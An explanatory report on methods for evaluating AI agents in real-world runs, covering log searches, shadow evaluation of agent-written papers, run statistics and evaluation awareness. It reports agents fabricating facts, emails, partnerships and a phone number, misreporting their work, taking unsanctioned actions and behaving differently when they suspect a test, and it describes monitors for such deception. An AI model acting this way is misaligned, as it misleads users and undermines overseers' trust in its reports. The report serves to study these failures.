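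The records of one run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Few people can read that much, so evaluators use language models to search the records, as CAISI did when it looked for cheating. Dubois and colleagues point out that no standard method exists yet and propose a series of steps, with example code that uses Inspect Scout, a free tool UK AISI built with the company Meridian Labs. UK AISI recommends looking for bugs and refusals that hide what a model can do, and for misreported progress and important omissions.

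AI Village illustrates how hard it is to judge a search's recall, the share of real events that the search finds. After discovering the false emails, the organisers searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception. They found 64 cases, about one per 1,700 summaries, in which an agent stated an intention to fabricate something and then did so, for example by reporting a made-up web address or an action it had never taken.

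A person spending ten seconds on each summary would need about 300 hours to read them all. An automatic search is faster, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of the summaries, reviewers would have to sort through about 1,090 false alarms to find the 64 real cases.

The figure of 64 also doesn't include every fabrication by the agents. The Claude agents had invented partnerships with charities without stating any intention to deceive, so even a perfect search for stated intentions would miss those inventions. The search also covered summaries, which may leave out an intention that the full reasoning contained. Higher recall would find more of the deceptions the organisers were looking for, but finding the rest would require a different search, such as one that compares the agents' claims with their actions.

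### Estimating how many events the reviewers missed

Evaluators can estimate recall by having two people review the same log independently. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half of all the fish.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 events in a log, such as invented facts, and another finds 10. Six of the events appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, so the second reviewer's recall seems to be about half. If 10 events are half of the total, the total is about 20. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the two counts and $m$ for the number in common, the estimate is

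$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20.$$

Together the reviewers found $12 + 10 - 6 = 16$ different events, so they probably missed about four.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the reviewers had only five events in common, it would rise to 24, with seven missed. If they had seven in common, it would fall to about 17, with two missed.

The method also assumes that the reviewers work independently. If they discuss the log, or if both are language models with similar training, they will tend to notice the same things, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of missing events too low. If they divide the work, with one concentrating on emails and the other on code, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high. False alarms also raise the estimate, because a harmless action that one reviewer mistakes for an event probably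 won't be on the other's list.

A harder problem is that the formula gives too low a total when some events are easier to spot than others. Suppose a log has 10 obvious events, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 obscure ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 11 events, and about 8.3 of them are on both lists, so the formula gives a total of about 14.6. Together the reviewers have found about 13.7 different events, so they would conclude that they had missed only about one, when they had missed about 16. The made-up phone number was probably one of the obscure events. The estimate is therefore safest as a lower limit, provided that the reviewers looked for the same things and checked what they found.

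Kapoor and colleagues released the full logs of CRUX #1 so that people with other interests and methods could search them. Outsiders can't repeat the run, because Apple's reviewers and the internet will have changed, but they can use the logs to check whether the evaluators described it correctly.

### Judging research without a test program

Apple's decision gave CRUX #1 a clear end point. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the second CRUX experiment, which needed another way to judge the result because most research has no such end point.

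Earlier evaluations of AI research mostly used one of two methods. In the first, an agent tries to improve a number, such as the speed of training a model, and a program checks the result. This leaves out the work of choosing a question and deciding what would answer it. In the second, researchers submit agent-written papers to conferences, where reviewers don't know who wrote them. But conference reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

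In a new method called shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of a finished but unpublished study and writes a paper on it. The researchers who did the study then review the agent's paper as if for a conference. Because the study is unpublished, the agent can't find the answer online or have learned it in training. The researchers have spent months on the question, so they are likely to notice errors that an ordinary reviewer would miss.

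Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. The first, known as Personas, examines whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second, TabPFN, concerns models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. Their accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy dropped but not when the data changed harmlessly.

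The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional computing credits, and open access to the web. It could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a review form.

The authors rejected both papers:

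| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, objected among other things to how the agent had measured traits. The agent had trained a model on text full of words typical of a trait and then measured the trait largely by counting such words, so a high score was almost guaranteed.

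A test program that ran the agents' code and compared the numbers would probably have missed both faults, because the code reproduced every result in their papers. A reviewer has to understand the question to see that the correct numbers don't support the conclusion.

The reviewers also praised the agents for surveying the literature well, running hundreds of hours of computing without trouble and starting from ideas much like the authors' own first attempts. One minor result in the Personas paper interested its reviewer. The agents could evidently do the engineering, and Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs to find out why the research had failed.

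### Five ways the research went wrong

The agents were poor judges of what a publishable paper requires. They relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as findings. Their reviewing subagent was also too generous, usually giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

Over some fifteen rounds of revision, the subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the experts later made. The agents responded without much imagination, adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

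The agents also failed to start over when they got stuck. The TabPFN agent considered and dismissed six approaches within the first 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it settled on arguing that the problem had no solution of the kind it was looking for. It routinely used subagents for other work, but never gave the problem to a new one that had no memory of the failed attempts.

The agents also used their resources poorly. Both spent less than half of their $3,000, although they could check the balance and the time at any moment. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again.

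Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions. The Personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. Each agent had a credit for the best of the outside reviewing tools, but only one used it. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

This diagnosis depends on how the team read the logs, and the marks alone would support hardly any of it. Some team members see a lack of creativity in the agents' response to criticism, while others think the agents had become locked into their early conclusions. A developer would need to know which explanation is right, since a more creative agent may still fail to reconsider its early conclusions.

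A bug in OpenClaw could explain part of the drift. It kept crashing the agents' sessions, so the evaluators changed the scaffold once to restart crashed sessions automatically. The restarted agent got a short summary of the error and a pointer to its project files. There were 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered much, because the run with more of them didn't go noticeably worse. But the two runs dealt with different questions, so this comparison isn't enough to rule out an effect.

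People intervened in two other ways. They extended the five-day deadline by 24 hours, and they asked the agents to rewrite papers that were almost unreadable. Unlike getting past a CAPTCHA, finishing on time and writing clearly are part of research. If the run had succeeded, this help would have weakened the claim that the agents could work alone. Because the papers were still poor after it, the help makes the failure more convincing.

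### The rerun with another model and scaffold

To check whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 had caused the earlier problems, the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold for its models. If the agent stopped early, a loop sent it back to work with a new review of its paper. The agent again ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and made no new contribution. Its draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices. It did find and use a data set with a real shift, an improvement on the mostly artificial ones in the earlier runs.

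Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the rerun reproduced nearly all the failures, which is fair evidence that the bug in OpenClaw wasn't the main cause. But some of the failure categories are broad enough to cover opposite behaviors. The first agents managed their resources badly by leaving more than half the money unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. A developer who trained agents to use more of their budget would fix the first problem and might worsen the second.

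Critics could object that the agents had only six days and $3,000, while the original authors worked for months and used much more computing. The team replies that the agents didn't use what they were given. That is true of the two main runs, but in the rerun GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of money just as it was starting to scale up its best idea. A larger budget might have helped it, although the reviewers' main complaints about the earlier papers were about judgement.

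### Objections to shadow evaluations

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Either fact could have made them harsher. They also co-wrote the evaluation, and Stephan Rabanser, who co-wrote the original TabPFN study, belongs to the core team that ran the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the lack of blinding but argue that the papers were too poor for blinding to change the verdict. Some evidence doesn't depend on the reviewers' taste. Readers can check the page counts, and the AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms.

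However, the AI reviewers' agreement with the experts is weaker support than it looks, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have agreed. One of the outside tools also recommended accepting early drafts. A better check would have other specialists grade a mix of the agents' papers and human papers on similar topics, without being told which were which.

Using other graders makes it harder to keep the answer from the agent. Kirgis and colleagues mention a similar project in the natural sciences, in which experts compared agents' papers with studies that other people had written. Those studies were already public, so an agent might find the answers. But when a study is unpublished, few people besides its authors know the question well enough to judge quickly. Evaluators therefore have to choose between reviewers with no stake in the result and a question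 whose answer the agent can't look up, unless they can pay outside experts to study the question first.

The run also covered only two papers, which the team chose because their questions call for creativity, so the result may not apply to more routine research. The agents had no option to report that they had failed, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative paper. The team couldn't properly test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research.

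Readers may also distrust the evaluators. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that they are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves rapidly without people. An experiment in which agents fail at AI research fits that view. They had a say in choosing the papers, designing the scaffold and reading the logs, and a preference could have influenced any of these without their noticing.

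Before the main runs, the team asked twelve collaborators with varied views to predict the results. The median prediction was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen, so the experiment didn't simply confirm what the group believed. The team also gave the agents generous budgets and tried to correct faults it had seen in rehearsals, for example by adding a rule that agents should explore for 48 hours before writing. It released the reviews and survey answers but withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the study that is still unpublished, so outsiders can check only part of the diagnosis for now.

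In May, Princeton University's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) described a plan to run a new experiment every one to two months. After CRUX #2 appeared that summer, the team announced follow-up runs on a larger set of papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 with better scaffolds. Kapoor and Narayanan would also like to add "adversarial collaborators" to the core team, meaning researchers who disagree with them and would share control over choosing the papers and reading the logs.

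## What can be concluded from a handful of runs

The first two CRUX experiments produced one app in the App Store and two rejected research papers. A single run can show that something is possible, as the app did. It is much weaker evidence about how often an agent would succeed, whether another agent would have done better, or which part of the set-up caused the result.

### How often an agent succeeds or fails

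If an agent succeeds in its only run, its success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% upwards. Statisticians commonly exclude rates that would produce so good a result less than 5% of the time, and an agent with a 5% success rate would succeed in a single run one time in 20. This lower limit is called a one-sided 95% confidence bound.

If an agent completes $n$ independent runs without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$. For about 30 or more runs, this is close to $3/n$.

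| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even 200 clean runs are weak evidence against rare failures. If a failure occurs on average once in 1,000 runs, a 200-run test has a $0.999^{200}$, or 82%, chance of missing it. An evaluator would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A company whose customers use the agent a million times should expect about 1,000 such failures.

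Rates from medium-sized samples are also imprecise. In the UK AI Security Institute's test with live internet access, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

A handful of failures is equally weak evidence that agents can't do something. Two rejected papers are consistent with a success rate as high as 78%. The median forecast of CRUX's collaborators was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, and if that was right, the chance of two rejections was 49%. The reviews and logs are stronger evidence, because they show that neither paper came close to acceptance and that both had similar faults.

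These bounds assume that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one task tend to have the same result. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, the expected figure would have been about 60%. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent ten times on each of 20 tasks. In the extreme case where the agent always gets the same result on the same task, the 200 runs provide only 20 independent observations, and the bound rises from 1.5% to 14%.

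The bounds also apply only to the conditions tested. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, took 618 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated apps, and added up to four everyday hazards to each. For example, one of the user's contacts might ask the agent to change a payment, or an error message might leave it unclear whether a payment had gone through. Across 16 models, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3% with all the hazards present. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56.0%.

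Extra attempts didn't make up the loss. For 12 of the 13 models that had four attempts, the best of the four with hazards was still worse than a single attempt without them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44% on its best of four with hazards and 93% on a single attempt without them. An evaluator could make thousands of clean runs and still badly underestimate how often the agent would fail elsewhere. But few real tasks contain several such hazards at once, so 31.3% isn't an estimate of everyday performance. Lia and Dipta describe the clean score as a ceiling on real-world performance. That goes too far, because a real user can answer questions or help the agent past an obstacle.

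### Repeated attempts at one task

An agent that succeeds on a task 80% of the time has a pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts) of about 99% and a pass^3 (success in all three) of about 51%.

In practice, the evaluator doesn't know the 80% and has to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, use the standard method. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $m$ runs, the estimates for that task are

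$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

Here $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $m$. With eight successes in ten runs, 56 of the 120 ways to choose three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 47%. Every choice contains at least one success, because only two runs failed, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. Both estimates are close to the true values for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, but such an agent could easily succeed in seven or nine runs out of ten.

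The simple formulas don't work with a benchmark's average success rate, because tasks differ in difficulty. Bjarnason and colleagues ran several agents ten times each on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. An agent based on the model DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. If it had had the same 34.4% chance on every task, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, which means it solved about 37% of tasks in some of the five attempts but not others, and 47% in none.

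### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times on two benchmarks, GAIA (165 tasks that involve web browsing and work with files) and a corrected set of 26 customer-service tasks from TAU-bench.

Rabanser and colleagues combine three qualities into a reliability score. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same results, takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time. Robustness is how well it copes with rephrased instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. They leave safety out of the score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

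Over these 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on TAU-bench and barely on GAIA. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning answers they gave with 80% confidence were right closer to 80% of the time. But on GAIA, they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. Most models coped well with faulty tools, but many still failed when someone rephrased the instructions.

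Part of the lag may come from how the study defines consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of its runs on a task, its consistency of outcome is $(2\hat p-1)^2$, so an agent that always fails scores as well as one that always succeeds. Suppose an agent's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 50% and then to 90%. Its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0 and then returns to 0.64, although the agent becomes more useful at each step.

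This definition suits someone who wants to know whether an agent behaves predictably, regardless of how capable it is. A shop owner cares more about consistent success, which pass^k measures. The definition makes it harder to interpret the finding that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task, but small models may also score as consistent because they fail the same tasks every time.

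The study used a single scaffold for each benchmark, and other scaffolds might give different results. Where possible, the researchers also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero, although few people use agents this way.

METR's time-horizon data allow a different comparison. Zhao cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. The ordinary time horizon is, on average, 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. An agent that completes hour-long tasks half the time would therefore have an even chance of four straight successes only on tasks of about 25 minutes. If this ratio is similar for old and new models, the length of task that agents can do reliably has grown as fast as the ordinary horizon. Newer agents would then be more reliable at any given task, but the tasks they can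 do reliably would still be much shorter than their headline time horizons suggest.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured reliability step by step. Larger models made fewer errors per step, but none was perfect on any non-trivial task. Even if each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, an agent will get through a 100-step task without an error only 37% of the time. An agent can do better by noticing and repairing its errors, but the agents in the study rarely recovered.

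### Which of two agents is better

The same agent can get noticeably different scores on the same benchmark from one run to the next. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best and worst of ten complete runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. A lead of two or three points based on one run per agent may therefore be due to luck. If each agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs have to differ by more than about four points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Averaging ten runs of each agent reduces that threshold to about 1.3 points.

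Runs can still differ when the temperature is set to zero, because small differences in how computers carry out and group the calculations can change a word. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs usually diverge within the first few percent of their text, after which each choice affects the next and the agent may end up with a different solution.

A field run varies even more, because it has no other tasks to average out chance. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent on 32 test cases. The agent's overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale between runs. It passed 15 cases every time and failed one every time, but its results on the other 16 varied. Someone who had tested it once on just one of those 16 could have judged it capable or not, depending on the run.

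On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the Qwen model scored 0.80 and Gemini 0.10 in the first run. In the third run, Qwen scored 0.10 and Gemini 0.70. Either run alone would seem to show a clear winner.

A lucky result on one task can raise an agent's average. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a set-up that led another by 0.054 overall after one run, and by 0.300 on a single task. Comparing agents task by task helps reveal such cases. It also helps when each agent is better at different tasks, because the winner then depends on the mix of tasks. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty, the software environment and the judge.

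Cost limits how much field evaluators can reduce the role of luck by repeating runs. Suppose agent A succeeds at publishing an app 60% of the time and agent B 50% of the time. With one run each, they tie half the time, and the worse agent comes out ahead 20% of the time. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level needs nearly 390 runs of each agent. At the $1,000 that the app cost CRUX, the runs for both agents would cost almost $800,000. Runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, by contrast, cost less than $2 each on average.

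Large differences between agents are much cheaper to detect than small ones. If agent A succeeds 90% of the time and agent B 50%, about 20 runs of each are enough, costing $40,000 in total. Evaluators can also learn more from each run by recording how far the agent got, what it spent and how often it needed help, since these vary even among successful runs. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate per dollar, or pass@k over many attempts, alongside the best result.

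### Whether evaluation needs shared tasks

Kapoor and colleagues cite an objection to field evaluation that goes beyond sample size. The statistician David Donoho called shared benchmarks the "secret sauce" behind 50 years of success in AI and machine learning. When everyone works on the same tasks with the same scoring rule, one group can see that another's method works better, adopt it and try to improve it. Two groups that each let an agent run a shop can't easily learn from each other like this. Anthropic's employees and the Wall Street Journal's journalists treated similar agents so differently that comparing profits reveals little about the agents.

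Kapoor and colleagues accept this loss, but reply that standardisation is one reason benchmarks are less valid for the most capable agents. Scripted customers, for instance, treat every agent alike but don't invent new tricks.

This is a good reason to use field runs to discover what agents can do and how they fail. It doesn't help a developer who needs to know whether last week's scaffold change was an improvement. Donoho's argument is about that kind of cumulative work, for which a benchmark with known faults may be more useful than an excellent field run that nobody can repeat.

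Evaluators can get some of the benefits of sharing by standardising the method and letting the tasks vary. In a shadow evaluation, each new group can use its own unpublished paper but keep the same budget, instructions and review form. One pair of papers still wouldn't be enough to rank two agents, but results from many groups could be combined. Evaluators would have to give both agents the same papers, or assign papers at random, so that neither gets the easier questions.

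### Why a run turned out as it did

An agent's failure may come from its model, its scaffold, its accumulated memory, the people who helped it or the website it was using. In a typical field run, the evaluator sees only one combination of these. Changing one element and running the agent again can separate them, but the result may hold only for that combination. Bjarnason and colleagues tested the following two models in the same two scaffolds, with ten runs in each:

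| Model | Success rate in nano-agent | Success rate in R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |

Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview performed about equally well in R2E-Gym, but in nano-agent Devstral-2 solved twice as many tasks. DeepSWE-preview had been trained in R2E-Gym, which may have helped it there. It would therefore be a mistake to credit a fixed number of points to the model and another to the scaffold, because the effect of each depends on the other.

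Kirgis and colleagues changed both the model and the scaffold when they reran the research experiment. This let them check whether the failures were specific to the original pair, but it can't show why GPT-5.6 Sol spent its money so much faster than the first agents. The model, the scaffold or chance could be responsible. Running each model several times in the other's scaffold would help to separate these explanations.

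A similar problem affects the team's conclusion that more reasoning improved the papers. In two pilot runs, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning and produced worse writing and thinner literature surveys. The team then increased the reasoning but also changed the agents' instructions in response to the pilots. More reasoning may well be the main explanation, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the new instructions.

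Even if only one element changes between two runs, the difference in their results may be due to chance. If an agent succeeds half the time in each of two scaffolds, a single run in each will give different results half the time. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) used five trials per task to compare two scaffolds, SimpleAgent and OpenHands, across six models and 17 tasks. Compared with answers that the models wrote in a single pass, SimpleAgent improved results for 41 combinations of model and task and worsened them for 12. OpenHands improved results for 31 and worsened them for 18.

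Some of these changes are surely noise, since an agent with a 50% chance of success will get different counts in two sets of five trials about 75% of the time. The balance of gains and losses is more informative, and it favours SimpleAgent. But 83 of the 510 OpenHands trials ended at a limit on time or text, compared with nine for SimpleAgent, so higher limits might narrow the gap.

Memory is harder to isolate because it depends on everything that happened earlier in the run. AI Village raises the question of whether a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro would also have blamed the software for its misclicks. The organisers could save the agent's notes, then start several copies with those notes and several without. If only the copies with notes blamed the software, the memory would be the cause. They could also give the notes to a different model to see whether it adopted the same belief.

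*The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) uses a laboratory version of this design. Its agents face the same scenario with no memory, a correct memory, an outdated one, or one that contains both the old and the new fact. The design would carry over to the Village's agents, though the results may not, because the models tested are small.

Evaluators can test the effect of human help in the same way, as Papailiopoulos and his collaborators did by running their coding agents with and without guidance. The effect of changes to the web is harder to test, because nobody can restore last year's version, which lacked the solutions people have posted since. Evaluators can partly address this by running the old and new agents at the same time, if the old model is still available, but they still have to check the logs for copied solutions.

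The effect of a single hazard is much easier to isolate in a simulated world. Lia and Dipta could add each hazard to a task separately and leave everything else unchanged, whereas a shop owner can't have the same customer repeat a request without the misleading email. In the experiment, an instruction from someone other than the user did the most damage, making agents fail 42.2% of the tasks they had otherwise passed.

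Researchers also disagree about whether agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on. From the shape of METR's time-horizon curve, Toby Ord concluded that agents' risk of failure per minute declines during a task. Zhao shows that the curve can't support this conclusion, because tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have a 50% risk of failure per hour and the other half 5%. The average risk in the first hour is 27.5%. Each task's risk stays the same, but by the third hour the average among surviving runs has dropped to about 15%, because most runs on the harder tasks have already failed.

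Repeated runs contain some of the missing information, because large differences between tasks make runs of the same task give similar results. Zhao's analysis of METR's earlier data is evidence against a constant or declining risk for five leading models, but it depends on several assumptions that can't be tested with those data. With METR's newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Agents may get worse as they work, or the later steps may be harder. Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths.

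### Whether the agent knew it was in a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested, may also influence a run. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, report that the most capable models can often recognise tests, and they have released a tool that measures how easily models recognise a given benchmark. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a study in which leading models distinguished records of tests from records of ordinary use better than chance, but worse than a simple human baseline.

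A model may also distinguish tests from ordinary use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones by reading internal activity in all six models studied. This shows that the internal activity contains the information, but not that the models use it. The classifier may also have picked up differences in style or subject unrelated to any concept of testing.

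The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites experiments in which reasoning about being in a test reduced models' covert misconduct, and removing that reasoning could increase it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) also write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' openly stated awareness had limited effect. It also cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at noticeably different rates depending on whether they thought they were being observed.

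These findings can all be true, since the effect may depend on the model and on what the test is about. Models also seem more sensitive to tests of safety than to tests of ability. At least one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's output so often mentioned that it was in a test.

OpenAI has tried to get around the problem by building tests from real ChatGPT conversations, which should contain few signs of a test. According to AI Productivity's *OpenAI Reveals How It Catches Coding Agents Misbehaving in Production*, the company removes identifying details from each conversation, deletes the original answer and has an unreleased model write a new one. Automated monitors then check the new answers for deception and other misconduct.

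OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* argues that such simulations are better than traditional tests at finding unexpected misconduct and estimating how often it would occur. It still recommends traditional tests for rare and severe dangers. The method is harder to apply to agents because, if the new model acts differently from the old one, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. The evaluator then has to simulate the response to that action, and an implausible response could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

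CRUX told its agents that they were being tested. Kapoor and colleagues reasoned that capable models would probably work this out anyway, and that future agents might find CRUX's published reports online. Telling the agent also let them explain what help it could ask for. They argue that awareness matters mainly for findings about conduct. An agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested, but an agent that is honest during a test may not be honest when it thinks nobody will check.

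The argument is stronger for successes than for failures, because an agent that recognises a test could put in less effort than it would in real work. A success can also mislead if the agent recognises the particular benchmark and looks up the answers. The rules of the test may have encouraged the app-building agent to invent its phone number, which makes that episode weaker evidence of how it would behave for an ordinary user.

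By late 2025, AI Village's agents increasingly assumed that they were in training or a test, even though the Village uses the live internet. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reasoned that it was "Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation". An agent that mistakes real people for part of a simulation may treat them with less care, so evaluators need to search field logs for this belief as well.

### Runs that nobody reports

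The calculations so far assume that readers know about every run, but people are more likely to publish striking ones. Suppose 20 teams each try something once, and it works 5% of the time. The chance that at least one team succeeds is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If one team succeeds and only that team publishes, readers see one success in one attempt. They can still conclude that the feat is possible, but they may greatly overestimate how often it works.

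What a success shows can depend on how many attempts were made. Kirgis and colleagues describe how a paper written by the AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI, passed the acceptance threshold of a conference workshop in 2025. Its developers had submitted three papers. One success in three attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. That range is wide, but it is much more informative than the accepted paper alone.

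Reporting only an agent's best run hides how much its scores vary between runs. In the *SaaS-Bench* task, Qwen and Claude Opus both had a best score of 0.80, but Qwen scored 0.10 in another run.

Striking failures are also more likely to be reported. People wrote about Claudius's tungsten cubes because they were funny, and a shop that sold crisps without incident for a month would have attracted much less attention. Someone who counts published successes and failures therefore can't estimate how common either is.

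Evaluators can reduce the problem by announcing a run before it starts and reporting every attempt, including those they abandoned. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed all five of their research runs, including two pilots whose papers they thought too poor to send to the expert reviewers. Kapoor and colleagues found that accounts of published field runs often come only from the people who ran the experiment, with little independent verification, so readers usually can't check how many attempts were made.

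## What records of ordinary use and trials with users add

A company that sells an agent collects records of its use whether or not anything striking happens, and may soon have millions. These records avoid the tiny samples and unreported attempts that make field runs hard to interpret. But users choose the tasks, and they probably choose ones they expect the agent to manage. They seldom record whether the result was good. They also correct the agent while it works, so a good result may be partly due to them.

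### Anthropic's records of Claude at work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sources from late 2025 and early 2026. One is Claude Code, whose sessions the company can follow from start to finish. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions by an agent) from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. Anthropic can't reliably link these calls into sessions, so it analysed them one by one. For privacy reasons, its researchers couldn't read the underlying data, and Claude classified it.

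The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, measured from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that better models can't be the whole explanation. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it bigger jobs. From mid-January the figure fell somewhat while the number of users doubled, but Claude probably hadn't become less capable.

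People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Users interrupted to supply missing context or a correction in 32% of cases, and in 7% because they had enough help to carry on alone, so an interruption does not always indicate a failure.

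In the API sample, 73% of calls seemed to have a person involved in some way, but that figure is probably too high because Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, seemed irreversible. Anthropic can't tell whether a financial trade really went through, and it suspects that many of the riskiest-looking calls came from security tests.

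Software engineering accounts for nearly half the calls, but not necessarily half of agent use. If one coding session makes 200 calls and 50 customer-service sessions make four each, coding accounts for half the calls but less than 2% of the sessions.

Anthropic also compares its turn lengths with METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly five hours, and concludes that people give models less freedom than the models could handle. But Anthropic acknowledges that METR measures the time a person would need for a task, while turn length measures how long Claude runs. Claude might do five hours of human work in 20 minutes. Users who need reliable results also have good reason to hand over tasks much shorter than the time horizon.

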